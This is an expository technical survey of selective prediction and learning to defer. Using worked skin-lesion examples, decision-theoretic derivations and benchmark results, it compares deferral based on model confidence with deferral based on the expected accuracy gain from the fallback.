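# Selective prediction: does deferral follow model confidence or expected accuracy gain?

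## The decision to defer and the two signals it can follow

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies predictors that may decline some cases. An ordinary classifier answers every case, even when it does no better than chance, but a selective classifier can leave some unanswered or for somebody else to handle. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970, and they see a current use for it in language models that pass uncertain questions to a stronger model.

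Suppose a skin clinic uses a model to label photographs of lesions as melanoma or benign. The system can also defer by sending a photograph to a dermatologist and recording the dermatologist's label instead. It could choose which photographs to send based on the model's confidence, deferring on those where the model is least sure. Or it could use the accuracy that the dermatologist would add, which depends on how accurate both the dermatologist and the model are on that lesion. These two signals do not necessarily select the same photographs.

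### Coverage, abstention and deferral

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions, f, which produces the label, and g, which equals 1 when the system answers case x and 0 when it declines. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, E[g(x)]. Selective risk is the error rate on those cases, E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)], where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If the clinic's model answers 800 photographs out of 1,000 and mislabels 40 of the 800, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls a mistake in an answer the system accepted a "silent" failure.

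Error usually falls as coverage falls. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network that correctly labelled about 93.5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and had it decline to answer when its highest class probability was below a threshold. The test error was 4.9% at 96% coverage and 0.9% at 79% coverage. A plot of error against coverage, called the risk–coverage curve, is the usual summary of a selective classifier.

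That curve does not depend on what happens to the cases the system declines, which is appropriate for abstention. In the narrow sense, abstention means declining to answer without naming another party who will answer instead. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it for language models as refusal to answer a query, and also counts partial forms, such as a refusal followed by a guess. Deferral hands the case to another party, called the fallback, whose answer then counts. In the clinic the fallback is the dermatologist, and elsewhere it is a panel or a second model.

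The difference shows up in the clinic's total number of correct labels. The model labeled 760 of its 800 photographs correctly. If the dermatologist labels 190 of the remaining 200 correctly, the total is 950, but if the dermatologist gets only 120 right, it is 880. Coverage and selective risk are the same in both cases. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI agents before businesses deploy them, rejects the deferral rate alone as a test of acceptability and scores the human review path together with the model.

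### Two kinds of confidence, and two ways for confidence to be good

The model's accuracy on case x, written p(x), is the probability that its answer is correct. Because any single label is either right or wrong, p(x) can be read as the fraction of lesions the model labels correctly among those that match x in every feature it can detect in a photograph. Nobody observes p(x) directly. The model's confidence is an estimate of p(x), and it may be inaccurate.

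An image classifier's confidence normally comes from its class probabilities. A language model's confidence can be measured in several ways. Token-probability confidence is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, usually corrected for length because long answers would otherwise look doubtful merely for being long. Verbal confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add behavioural signs such as hedging and refusal, and warn that these signals are not interchangeable.

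Verbal confidence and token-probability confidence can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports mean verbal confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token-probability confidence on the same items, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One of the models was Gemma-3-4B, a small model that got under 16% of the items right, so gaps this large may not carry over to stronger models. The results are still a reason to specify which measure "the model's confidence" refers to.

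Either signal can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of correct answers. For example, about 70% of answers with confidence 0.7 should be right. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a signal that ranks every pair correctly.

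A model can have either property without the other. Take two models that each label ten photographs and get six right:

| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Inflated model | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

The flat model has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same constant confidence of 0.6 to illustrate this in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. The inflated model overstates its accuracy by 33 points, yet it gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a similar combination of strong discrimination and high calibration error in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families.

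Ranking and calibration affect deferral differently. If the dermatologist has time for four photographs in ten, only the ranking matters. The inflated model defers exactly its four mistakes, while the flat model can do no better than pick four at random. If the clinic instead defers every photograph with confidence below 0.8, the inflated model defers none and all four mistakes go through, while the flat model defers all ten. Calibration also matters when comparing the model with another party. If a model is never right when it reports a confidence of 0.90, that figure can't usefully be compared with a dermatologist's track record.

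Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for how well confidence signals distinguish correct answers from wrong ones in factual question answering, and found most between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28%. The reviewed measurements include GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so the range may be out of date for the newest models, but the arithmetic of the trade-off doesn't depend on which model produced the numbers.

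The AUROC of a confidence signal can also depend on how the confidence is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open language models fixed on four question sets and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. When that text was a bare question, token-probability confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for verbal confidence. When it was the prompt that had produced the answer, the mean rose to 0.757, above verbal confidence. Claims that one kind of confidence outperforms the other should therefore state how confidence was measured.

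### What the fallback adds

The expected accuracy gain from deferring also depends on the fallback. Let q(x) be fallback accuracy, the probability that the fallback answers case x correctly, and let p(x) be the same probability for the model. The expected gain is then q(x) − p(x). In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that a rule based on this difference is optimal for a cascade, in which one model passes some inputs to another that uses more compute.

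The confidence rule defers the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, while the gain rule defers those where the expected accuracy gain is highest.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which proposed "learning to defer", gives a medical example in which deferring on low confidence and deferring on expected accuracy gain lead to different decisions. A model is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment, so a confidence rule would send such lesions to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer even though it is unsure. On other cases, the doctor may be so good that the model should defer even when it is fairly sure.

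An example with invented numbers shows how deferring by confidence can reduce accuracy. Suppose a dermatologist has time to review only one of two lesions. On the pale lesion, the model is correct with probability p = 0.55 and the dermatologist with probability q = 0.50. On the dark lesion, p = 0.80 and q = 0.98. Assume the model's confidence equals p(x) exactly, so that estimation error can't explain the loss.

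The confidence rule sends the pale lesion, because 0.55 is lower than 0.80. The gain there is −0.05, so the deferral makes a correct label less likely. The gain rule sends the dark lesion, where the gain is +0.18. In a clinic that sees equal numbers of pale and dark lesions, overall accuracy comes out as follows:

| Share of cases deferred | Confidence rule | Gain rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 67.5% |
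| Half | 65.0% | 76.5% |
| All | 74.0% | 74.0% |

Each column is a small deferral curve that plots the combined accuracy of the model and fallback against the share of cases deferred. The curves must meet at both ends because there is no choice of which cases to defer when none or all are deferred. In between, accuracy under the confidence rule drops below that of the model alone, so the clinic would pay for a dermatologist's time and get more wrong labels.

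The model's confidence in this example is already exact, so better confidence estimates would not help. The two rules disagree because q varies from lesion to lesion and the confidence rule does not use it. If the dermatologist's accuracy were 0.90 on both lesions, the gains would be 0.35 for the pale lesion and 0.10 for the dark one, and both rules would defer the pale lesion. More generally, the rules defer the same cases whenever ranking by low p(x) and ranking by high q(x) − p(x) give the same order. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that the orders can differ when the fallback is a specialist that is strong on one group of cases and weak on the rest.

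The confidence rule still has a practical advantage, because it needs only the model. The gain rule also needs an estimate of q(x), which requires a record of the fallback's past answers on cases with known outcomes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, assume access to such samples. They also note that the expert may have information the model never sees, which makes it harder to predict where the expert will do well. A clinic can score its model on thousands of archived photographs but may have only a few dozen pale lesions on which to score a particular dermatologist. If the estimate of the gain is bad enough, deferring on it could give worse results than deferring on confidence alone.

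### What systems should do and what they do

The first question is normative and asks which signal should govern deferral. The answer depends on accuracies and costs, and we can calculate it by hand for the clinic. The second question is behavioural and asks which signal best predicts a system's choices when it decides for itself whether to answer. We can read this from the code if the system uses a hand-written confidence threshold, but we need experiments to find out for a language model that has the option to pass a question on.

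Which deferral rule is optimal and which rule a model follows are separate questions. The proof that the gain rule is optimal holds whether or not any existing system follows it. A language model's habits come from its training, and if that training never rewarded it for considering the fallback's strengths, there is little reason to expect it to do so. Likewise, finding that a model defers strictly by confidence would not show that it should, and the pale lesion still ought not to be deferred.

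In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They found that verbal confidence helped to predict abstention even after they accounted for token-probability confidence. Verbal confidence was worse at telling right answers from wrong, however, so a signal can help to explain a model's behavior even if a designer would choose a different one. The models could abstain but had no fallback to defer to, so the experiment could not test whether q(x) affects deferral.

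An observer also can't tell from good results which signal a system follows. If the dermatologist is equally accurate on every lesion, a system that follows confidence sends the same photographs to the dermatologist as one that follows expected gain, so no amount of logged data from that clinic would distinguish them. To tell them apart, an observer needs lesions on which the dermatologist's accuracy differs, like the pale one and the dark one, or an experiment that changes the fallback's accuracy while keeping the model's fixed.

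## What decision theory says the rule should be

### Chow's rule and its fixed price

If we ignore the dermatologist for now, the clinic's model can either label a photograph or decline it. A wrong label incurs a loss of 1, a correct label incurs no loss, and declining incurs a loss of c, which is the same for every photograph. If c = 0.2, five refusals add up to the same loss as one error. The model labels photograph x correctly with probability p(x), so the expected loss from labeling it is 1 − p(x). The clinic should therefore decline when 1 − p(x) is greater than c, or equivalently when p(x) is below 1 − c.

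Chow described this optimal rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and most later work on abstention starts from it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-label case. At c = 0.2, the model should answer "melanoma" when the probability of melanoma is above 0.8, answer "benign" when it is below 0.2, and decline in between. The answer is "melanoma" for a lesion at 0.88 and for one at 0.96, so a system can follow Chow's rule without a precise estimate of p(x), as long as it knows which side of each threshold a case falls on.

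Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rates alone, because cases right at the threshold are wrong with probability c. If the clinic lowers its threshold slightly from 0.80 and the model answers another 1% of all photographs, errors rise by about 0.2% of all photographs. The clinic can calculate this increase without checking any labels.

Setting a penalty for refusals can be awkward, for instance when the harms of errors and refusals are measured in different units. The designer can instead seek the highest coverage that keeps selective risk under a target, or the lowest selective risk that keeps coverage above a target. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that in both problems an optimal system answers the cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and declines those above it, as under Chow's rule.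 If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, the system answers a random share of them to meet the target. Any score that puts the cases in the same order as p(x) is enough to build such a system.

These results assume that the score orders cases by the true p(x). *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This could help when a model's confidence is too high on melanomas but not on benign lesions, because a single confidence threshold then amounts to two different thresholds on p(x).

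### A fallback that can be wrong

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every declined case. But when a dermatologist labels the declined photographs, the expected loss from declining depends on how likely the dermatologist is to be wrong. Mao and colleagues object to a constant penalty for this reason and suggest using the expert's error plus a fixed fee. In the simplest version, the expected loss from deferring case x is 1 − q(x) + c, where q(x) is the probability that the dermatologist is right and c is now only the fee for the dermatologist's time.

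*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for declining varies from case to case. The model declines x when p(x) is at most 1 minus that penalty. Substituting 1 − q(x) + c for the penalty gives p(x) ≤ q(x) − c. The clinic should therefore defer when the expected accuracy gain, q(x) − p(x), is at least as large as the fee, c.

Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the same result in three steps from the total risk of a two-model cascade. Let r(x) equal 1 if the system defers case x and 0 if the model answers.

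1. Write down the average cost. An answered case costs 1 − p(x) and a deferred case costs 1 − q(x) + c, so R(r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · (1 − p(x)) + r(x) · (1 − q(x) + c)].
2. Collect the terms that contain r(x). This gives R(r) = E[1 − p(x)] + E[r(x) · (p(x) − q(x) + c)]. The first part is the model's error rate when it answers everything, and no deferral rule can change it.
3. Make the second part as small as possible. Each case contributes either nothing or p(x) − q(x) + c, so the system should defer exactly the cases on which that expression is negative.

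The optimal rule is therefore to defer when q(x) − p(x) > c (their Proposition 3.1). When the gain exactly equals the fee, either choice is optimal. With no fee, the rule reduces to the one Mozannar and Sontag proved earlier, which defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. With a perfect fallback, where q(x) = 1 everywhere, it becomes Chow's rule again and defers when p(x) < 1 − c. More generally, the rule is a fixed threshold on p(x) whenever the fallback is equally accurate on every case.

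When the fallback is a dermatologist, q(x) averages over differences between dermatologists and over whatever they know that the photograph leaves out. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove for squared error that replacing the spread of experts' predictions with a single typical prediction gives a biased estimate of the team's loss. The same mistake is possible with labels. If three dermatologists in five would label a lesion correctly, their majority vote is correct, but one of them chosen at random is correct with probability q(x) = 0.6.

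### From a price to a budget

A clinic is more likely to know how many photographs its dermatologist can read than how much an error costs in euros. The triage theorem of Okati and colleagues covers this situation. For any fixed model, if at most a share b of the cases can go to the human, the policy with the lowest expected loss defers a case when the model's expected loss on it exceeds the human's by more than some threshold t. When the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, that difference is (1 − p(x)) − (1 − q(x)), or q(x) − p(x).

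The theorem also sets the threshold t, which is the value, zero or higher, that minimises t · b + E[max(q(x) − p(x) − t, 0)]. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives P(q(x) − p(x) > t) = b, so the clinic should send the photographs with the largest gains first until it has used up the budget. If the share of cases with a positive gain is less than b, t stays at zero and the clinic leaves part of the budget unused, because sending more photographs would only add errors. Okati and colleagues also prove that some deferral improves on a fully automated model whenever the human has the lower average loss on some group of cases, even if the model is better overall.

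The same logic applies to longer chains. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) studies cascades in which a question can pass through several language models, each with its own confidence threshold. When the thresholds are optimal, the expected accuracy gain per unit of further cost is the same at each one. Otherwise, shifting some spending to escalations where a dollar buys more accuracy would raise expected accuracy at the same total cost.

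### Four types of lesion

Suppose the clinic sees four equally common types of lesion and the dermatologist can read half of the photographs. The numbers are invented, and the model's confidence again equals p(x).

| Lesion type | p | q | Gain | Confidence rule | Gain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | defers | keeps |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | defers | defers |
| C | 0.80 | 0.97 | +0.17 | keeps | defers |
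| D | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 | keeps | keeps |

The model alone classifies 71.25% of photographs correctly. The confidence rule defers types A and B, giving a combined accuracy of (0.45 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 4 = 77.5%. The gain rule defers B and C, giving (0.50 + 0.90 + 0.97 + 0.95) / 4 = 83.0%. That is higher than the 82.0% the dermatologist would achieve by reading every photograph, at half the workload.

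Other budgets give the following accuracies, with random deferral for comparison:

| Share deferred | Random | Confidence rule | Gain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.25% | 71.25% | 71.25% |
| 25% | 73.94% | 70.00% | 78.75% |
| 50% | 76.63% | 77.50% | 83.00% |
| 75% | 79.31% | 81.75% | 83.25% |
| 100% | 82.00% | 82.00% | 82.00% |

If the clinic can defer 25% of the photographs, the confidence rule selects only type A and does worse than picking photographs at random. The gain rule does best when the clinic defers 75%. By the triage theorem, the clinic should stop there, because only type A photographs remain.

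### What a wrong deferral decision costs

Jitkrittum and colleagues also give a formula for how much a rule loses by departing from the optimal one, their Corollary 3.2. Write α(x) = p(x) − q(x) + c, the quantity in the third step of the derivation. The excess risk of a rule r over the optimal rule r* is

R(r) − R(r*) = E[(1[r(x) = 1] − 1[α(x) < 0]) · α(x)],

where 1[·] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The bracket is zero wherever the two rules agree. Where they disagree, the case adds the distance between its gain and the fee, whichever way the mistake goes. Mistakes on borderline cases are therefore cheap.

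In the four-type example, a fee of 0.10 makes the optimal rule defer only types B and C. The confidence rule at a 50% budget mistakenly defers type A, whose gain is 0.15 below the fee, and keeps type C, whose gain is 0.07 above it. The resulting excess is (0.15 + 0.07) / 4 = 0.055, which matches the difference between 83.0% and 77.5%.

If the clinic pays that fee and has no fixed budget, it can choose a better confidence threshold. The best one defers types A, B and C, so the only remaining mistake is deferring type A, which leaves an excess of 0.0375. No confidence threshold can remove that excess, because type A has lower confidence than type C, and any threshold that defers C also defers A.

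The formula also limits the damage from a poor estimate of the gain. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a rule using an estimated gain has an excess risk of at most twice the estimate's root-mean-square error. A tighter limit follows from Corollary 3.2. The rule makes a wrong decision only when the estimated and true gains fall on opposite sides of the fee, so the true gain is at least as close to the fee as it is to the estimate. The excess risk therefore can't exceed the estimate's mean absolute error. At a fee of 0.10, a rule whose gain estimates are off by less than 3.75 percentage points on average is certain to beat every confidence threshold in the example. A rule with worse estimates might still beat them, but this limit doesn't guarantee it.

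### When the confidence rule is just as good

Lemma 4.1 in the same paper formalizes the point that the two rules agree when they rank cases alike. The two deferral curves coincide if, for any two cases x and x′, p(x) ≤ p(x′) holds exactly when p(x) − q(x) ≤ p(x′) − q(x′). "Confidence" in this lemma means the true p(x), so the result doesn't cover a model whose confidence ranks its own answers badly.

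The paper's prose claims that the curves are equal "if and only if" the orders agree. The proof shows only that equal orders give equal curves, and the converse is false. Suppose two case types are equally common, one with p = 0.50 and q = 0.70 and the other with p = 0.60 and q = 0.80. The gain is 0.20 for both. Sorting by p separates the types, but sorting by gain leaves them tied, so the lemma's condition fails. Yet deferring any half of the cases gives 65% accuracy, so the confidence rule does as well as any other rule could.

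An auxiliary lemma in the paper's appendix states that two rules give the same accuracy if and only if r(x) · (q(x) − p(x)) has the same average under both. It follows that the confidence rule is optimal at every budget only if the gain never rises as p rises and cases with equal p have equal gain, apart from exceptions with zero total probability. If one group of cases had both lower p and lower gain than another, and the budget ran out after the first group, the confidence rule would defer the wrong group, and swapping equal numbers of cases between the groups would raise accuracy. So "if and only if" is nearly right, and it is wrong mainly about ties in the gain.

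A clinic with a single fixed budget only needs the two rules to defer the same cases at that budget. If the dermatologist's accuracy on type A were 0.75 instead of 0.45, the gain there would be 0.25, and both rules would defer A and B at a 50% budget. They would still disagree at 25%, where the confidence rule would start with A and the gain rule with B.

The condition is simpler when fallback accuracy depends only on model accuracy, so that q = f(p) for some function f. The gain is then f(p) − p, which falls as p rises as long as f rises by less than one point for each point of p. The orders therefore agree when fallback accuracy is constant, since f then has zero slope. They also agree if the dermatologist finds the model's hard cases somewhat harder, say with q rising by half a point for each point of p.

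At a slope of one, all the gains are equal, so it doesn't matter which cases the clinic sends. Above one, the confidence rule sends cases in the reverse of the best order. In the four-type example, q rises by 45 points between types A and B while p rises by only 10, a slope of 4.5. The slope is 0.35 from B to C and slightly negative from C to D. All of the confidence rule's losses in the example come from putting type A first in the queue when it should be last.

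### Where the two rules part

The most obvious way to get a steep slope is to use a specialist as the fallback. In Jitkrittum and colleagues' formal version, the specialist's accuracy outside its specialty is at chance, which is 1/L for L possible labels. If the model is also weak there, its confidence will be lowest on those cases, so the confidence rule will send them to a specialist that can only guess. Type A is a mild case of this. The paper's experiments with an image classifier specialised in dogs fit the argument.

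Label noise causes waste instead. Suppose the recorded diagnosis for some lesions is effectively random because someone mixed up the samples. Neither the model nor the dermatologist can match a random record more often than chance, so p(x) = q(x) = 1/L and the gain is zero. These cases also have the lowest p(x). If they make up 10% of the photographs and the dermatologist can read 20%, the confidence rule uses half of the dermatologist's readings on them. Accuracy on those lesions doesn't fall, but the clinic pays the fee for each reading, and the dermatologist has less time for cases where a reading would improve accuracy.

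A change in the data after training can break the link between confidence and p(x). After the clinic buys a new camera, the model might report 0.9 on photographs that it labels correctly only 60% of the time. The confidence rule would then keep cases it should send to the dermatologist, even if the dermatologist were equally good on every case. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the reliability of confidence-based deferral under such shifts as largely unexplored. The gain rule can also fail, since its estimates may rely on records from the old camera.

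*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a test for whether a confidence signal still works on held-out cases. Accuracy on the answered cases never falls as the confidence threshold rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence whose cases are more accurate, on average, than all the cases above the band taken together. A stricter condition, that higher confidence never goes with lower accuracy for any pair of cases, is sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose three equally common confidence levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have accuracies of 60%, 50% and 90%. The cases at 0.5 are more accurate than those at 0.7, but accuracy on the answered cases still climbs from 67% to 70% to 90% as the threshold rises.

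According to Doku, the test tends to succeed when uncertainty comes from missing data, such as a new user with few ratings, and to fail when the uncertainty comes from a change over time. On film ratings split by date, Doku used the number of past ratings as the confidence signal. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but discarding 25% raised it to 1.035.

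Doku's conditions concern only the answered cases and do not include q(x). In the four-type example, the model meets both conditions perfectly. Accuracy on the answered cases rises from 71.25% to 78.3% when the system declines type A, and would reach 95% if it answered only type D. But combined accuracy falls to 70.0% when the system sends the type A photographs to the dermatologist. Meeting the conditions is therefore good evidence for a confidence threshold when the system abstains, but only weak evidence when it defers.

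The last source of divergence is difficulty that the model and the fallback share. A blurred photograph is hard for everybody, so low confidence can be a sign that the dermatologist will fail too. Bouchard has an identity that measures the effect. For a two-model cascade, take the accuracy of the confidence rule minus the accuracy of random deferral, and average it over all budgets. The result equals

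a(1 − a) · (AUROC₁ − ½) − b(1 − b) · (AUROC₂ − ½).

a and b are the overall accuracies of the model and the fallback. AUROC₁ measures how well the model's confidence separates its own correct answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well that same confidence separates the fallback's correct answers from its wrong ones. A signal that picks up difficulty shared by the model and the fallback raises both terms, and the second counts against it.

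For the four lesion types, AUROC₁ is a respectable 0.74, but AUROC₂ is 0.84, so the model's confidence predicts whether the dermatologist will be right better than it predicts whether the model will be. The two terms are 0.0484 and 0.0500. Averaged over all budgets, the confidence rule does 0.16 percentage points worse than sending photographs at random, which a designer who checked only the model's AUROC would not foresee. The gain rule does about 3.8 points better than random.

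Bouchard also tested this in simulation, giving language models artificial confidence scores. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model to a two-model cascade improved accuracy on four of five benchmarks. When the scores had the same AUROC but also reflected difficulty shared across models, the improvement didn't last, because the cascade escalated many questions that the later models also got wrong. *JevCascade* (2026) similarly observes that a small model's low confidence need not identify the items that a larger version would fix. It reports that a confidence gate did not beat random routing on every data source, and recommends checking the gate for each model and dataset before use.

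Shared errors at high confidence are harmful in another way. A cascade can be more accurate than its fallback only if it keeps cases that the model gets right and the fallback gets wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked for such cases in cascades of automated text graders, where an inexpensive model called Jev Choice ran before a fallback judge. On the test sets with graded scores, the best cascade for each set had at most 14 such cases. The rate of repeated errors was highest among Jev Choice's most confident verdicts, which are the ones a cascade keeps, at 80.5% to 92.8% against a baseline of 33.6% to 63.7%. The gain rule would not recover much here, since deferring a case that both judges get wrong does not improve accuracy.

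Estimating q(x) is useful only when the system can predict where the fallback will err. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that if nothing available before deferral predicts those errors, the best estimate of the fallback's accuracy on every case is its overall average, even though q(x) varies. A rule based on estimated gain then ranks cases by p(x) alone, as the confidence rule does.

### Training the model for the cases it will keep

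The analysis so far takes the model as fixed and considers only which cases to defer. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this is suboptimal, because a model trained without considering deferral can't adapt to the expert.

Suppose dark lesions make up 60% of the clinic's cases and pale lesions 40%, and the dermatologist is right on every dark lesion and 60% of pale ones. A small model trained on all the photographs gets 75% right in each group. A model of the same size that concentrates on pale lesions gets 95% of those right and 55% of the dark ones. Alone, the concentrated model is right on 71% of cases and the all-round model on 75%. But both models should send every dark lesion to the dermatologist and keep the pale ones, and then the team with the concentrated model is right on 98% of cases and the team with the all-round model on 90%. The gain rule makes the right deferrals for each model,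 but it can't change what the model learned in training.

Mozannar and Sontag's example has the same structure. Their classifier can only draw a straight boundary between the labels. The expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, where the boundary is too complicated for the classifier or depends on information that only the expert has. A classifier trained on everybody has to fit both groups with one straight boundary, so it is unlikely to separate the labels well in either. If it is trained jointly with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group while the rule sends the larger one to the expert.

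Okati and colleagues express the same idea in terms of gradients, which describe how small changes to a model's parameters alter its loss. At the optimum for full automation, the gradients over all cases sum to zero. If the gradients on the deferred cases don't sum to zero, neither do those on the kept cases, so changing the parameters can still reduce the loss on the cases the model answers. A model trained for full automation is then suboptimal for the team.

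The problem comes from limited models and limited data. Mozannar and Sontag also prove that, with no restriction on the form of the classifier, the best one for the team picks the most probable label for each case, as it would without an expert. If a designer has to use an existing model unchanged, the gain rule is still the best available.

Where retraining is possible, training the classifier and the deferral rule together can make a sizeable difference. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 trials on artificial data with two groups, using linear classifiers and an expert who followed the optimal rule on one group. Their baseline trained a classifier on all the data and then deferred whenever the estimated confidence in the expert was higher, so it already compared p with q. Joint training beat this baseline by an average of 6.39 percentage points (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06), but only with the setting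 that gave the classifier no reward for fitting cases the expert gets right. The standard setting still rewarded the classifier for fitting every case, and joint training then did no better than the baseline.

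## Comparisons of deferral rules on benchmarks

### Replaying recorded answers

Joint training changes both the model and the deferral rule, so it can't show how much a rule helps an existing model. To measure that, researchers freeze the model and the fallback and vary only the rule. They run both on every item of a labelled test set and store the answers. They then sort the items by each rule's score, use the fallback's answers for the top 10% and the model's for the rest, and count the correct ones. Repeating this for other percentages gives the deferral curve. The stored answers are the same for every rule, so a gap between two curves must come from differences in which items the rules defer.

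Suppose the skin clinic has such records for 1,000 photographs:

| | Dermatologist right | Dermatologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 600 | 150 |
| Model wrong | 200 | 50 |

The model is right on 75% of the 1,000 photographs and the dermatologist on 80%. They are both right or both wrong on 650, so deferring those doesn't change accuracy. A rule with perfect hindsight would defer only the 200 that the dermatologist gets right and the model gets wrong, for a combined accuracy of 95%. With random deferral, accuracy rises linearly on average, from 75% when no photographs are deferred to 80% when all are. Jitkrittum and colleagues use hindsight rules, which they call oracles, to measure how much room there is for improvement. A clinic could not use an oracle, because it requires the dermatologist's answer before the decision to defer.

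A replay measures what a rule would achieve if a designer installed it, but it can't show what a system would choose, because the researcher's script makes every choice. The method also assumes that the dermatologist would give the same labels if shown only the deferred photographs, and that one decision doesn't affect the next case. The second assumption is safe for a folder of photographs but not for an agent playing a game.

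### Learning the gain from records

A rule that a clinic can use has to estimate the gain before the fallback answers. Jitkrittum and colleagues do this by training a small neural network, the scorer, on held-out cases for which they have the answers of both parties. They compare three versions, which differ in the number the scorer learns to predict:

| Estimator | What the scorer learns to predict | What the records must contain |
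|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the fallback is right, −1 if only the model is right, 0 otherwise | Both answers and the correct label |
| Diff-Prob | The fallback's probability for the correct label, minus the model's | Both sets of probabilities and the correct label |
| MaxProb | The fallback's confidence, from which the rule then subtracts the model's | The fallback's probabilities |

Diff-01 is the most direct rule. Suppose the records include 100 lesions of type B, of which the model labels 60 correctly and the dermatologist 90. The targets add up to 30, regardless of how many lesions both label correctly, so their average is 0.30, the accuracy gain from deferring. The scorer minimises squared error, so its best prediction is this average. With enough records and a flexible enough scorer, Diff-01 therefore approaches q(x) − p(x).

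Diff-Prob has a finer target than Diff-01. If the fallback gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.6, the Diff-Prob target is 0.3, while the Diff-01 target is 0 because both predictions are correct. But a dermatologist who supplies only labels provides no class probabilities, so Diff-01 is the option for a human fallback.

MaxProb has the advantage of not needing correct labels, but it does need the fallback's confidence to be reliable, and a specialist's may not be. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a network only on pictures of dogs and found that it could be highly confident about pictures of other things. A rule that relies on that confidence may send the network pictures it can't label.

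The scorer's inputs are the model's ten highest class probabilities, the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are), and the model's predicted class, but not the image itself. The predicted class matters most for the question here because it lets the scorer learn where the fallback is strong. If the fallback is good at dogs, the scorer, unlike the confidence rule, can learn to defer when the model predicts a dog breed, even with fairly high confidence.

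### Generalists, specialists, noise and shift

Jitkrittum and colleagues first tested a case where the confidence rule should, in theory, work well. A small image classifier, MobileNet V2, deferred to a larger one, EfficientNet B0. Both were trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The confidence rule was highly competitive with the learned rules. It was also competitive on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where a tiny model deferred to a very accurate one.

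They then made the fallback a specialist by training it on all the pictures for the 119 dog classes but only 4% or 2% of the others. The learned rules now did better than the confidence rule, especially when the budget was small. A plot of confidence against outcomes showed that the confidence rule went wrong because low confidence systematically overstated the chance that the model was wrong and the fallback right.

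The label-noise experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with random labels given to the training images in 10 or 25 of the classes. The learned rules had higher accuracy than confidence-based deferral over a wide range of budgets. They did not defer images with extremely low confidence, which neither network could label correctly, and used the budget on other images. The result also held in a chain of three networks, and on a version of ImageNet with a 60% rate of real labelling errors.

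In the distribution-shift test, some classes had 500 training images each and the rest had 50, while the test set had equal numbers of every class. The larger network was more accurate on the rare classes. Diff-01 detected this difference and deferred images from those classes, and its advantage over the confidence rule grew as more classes were made rare.

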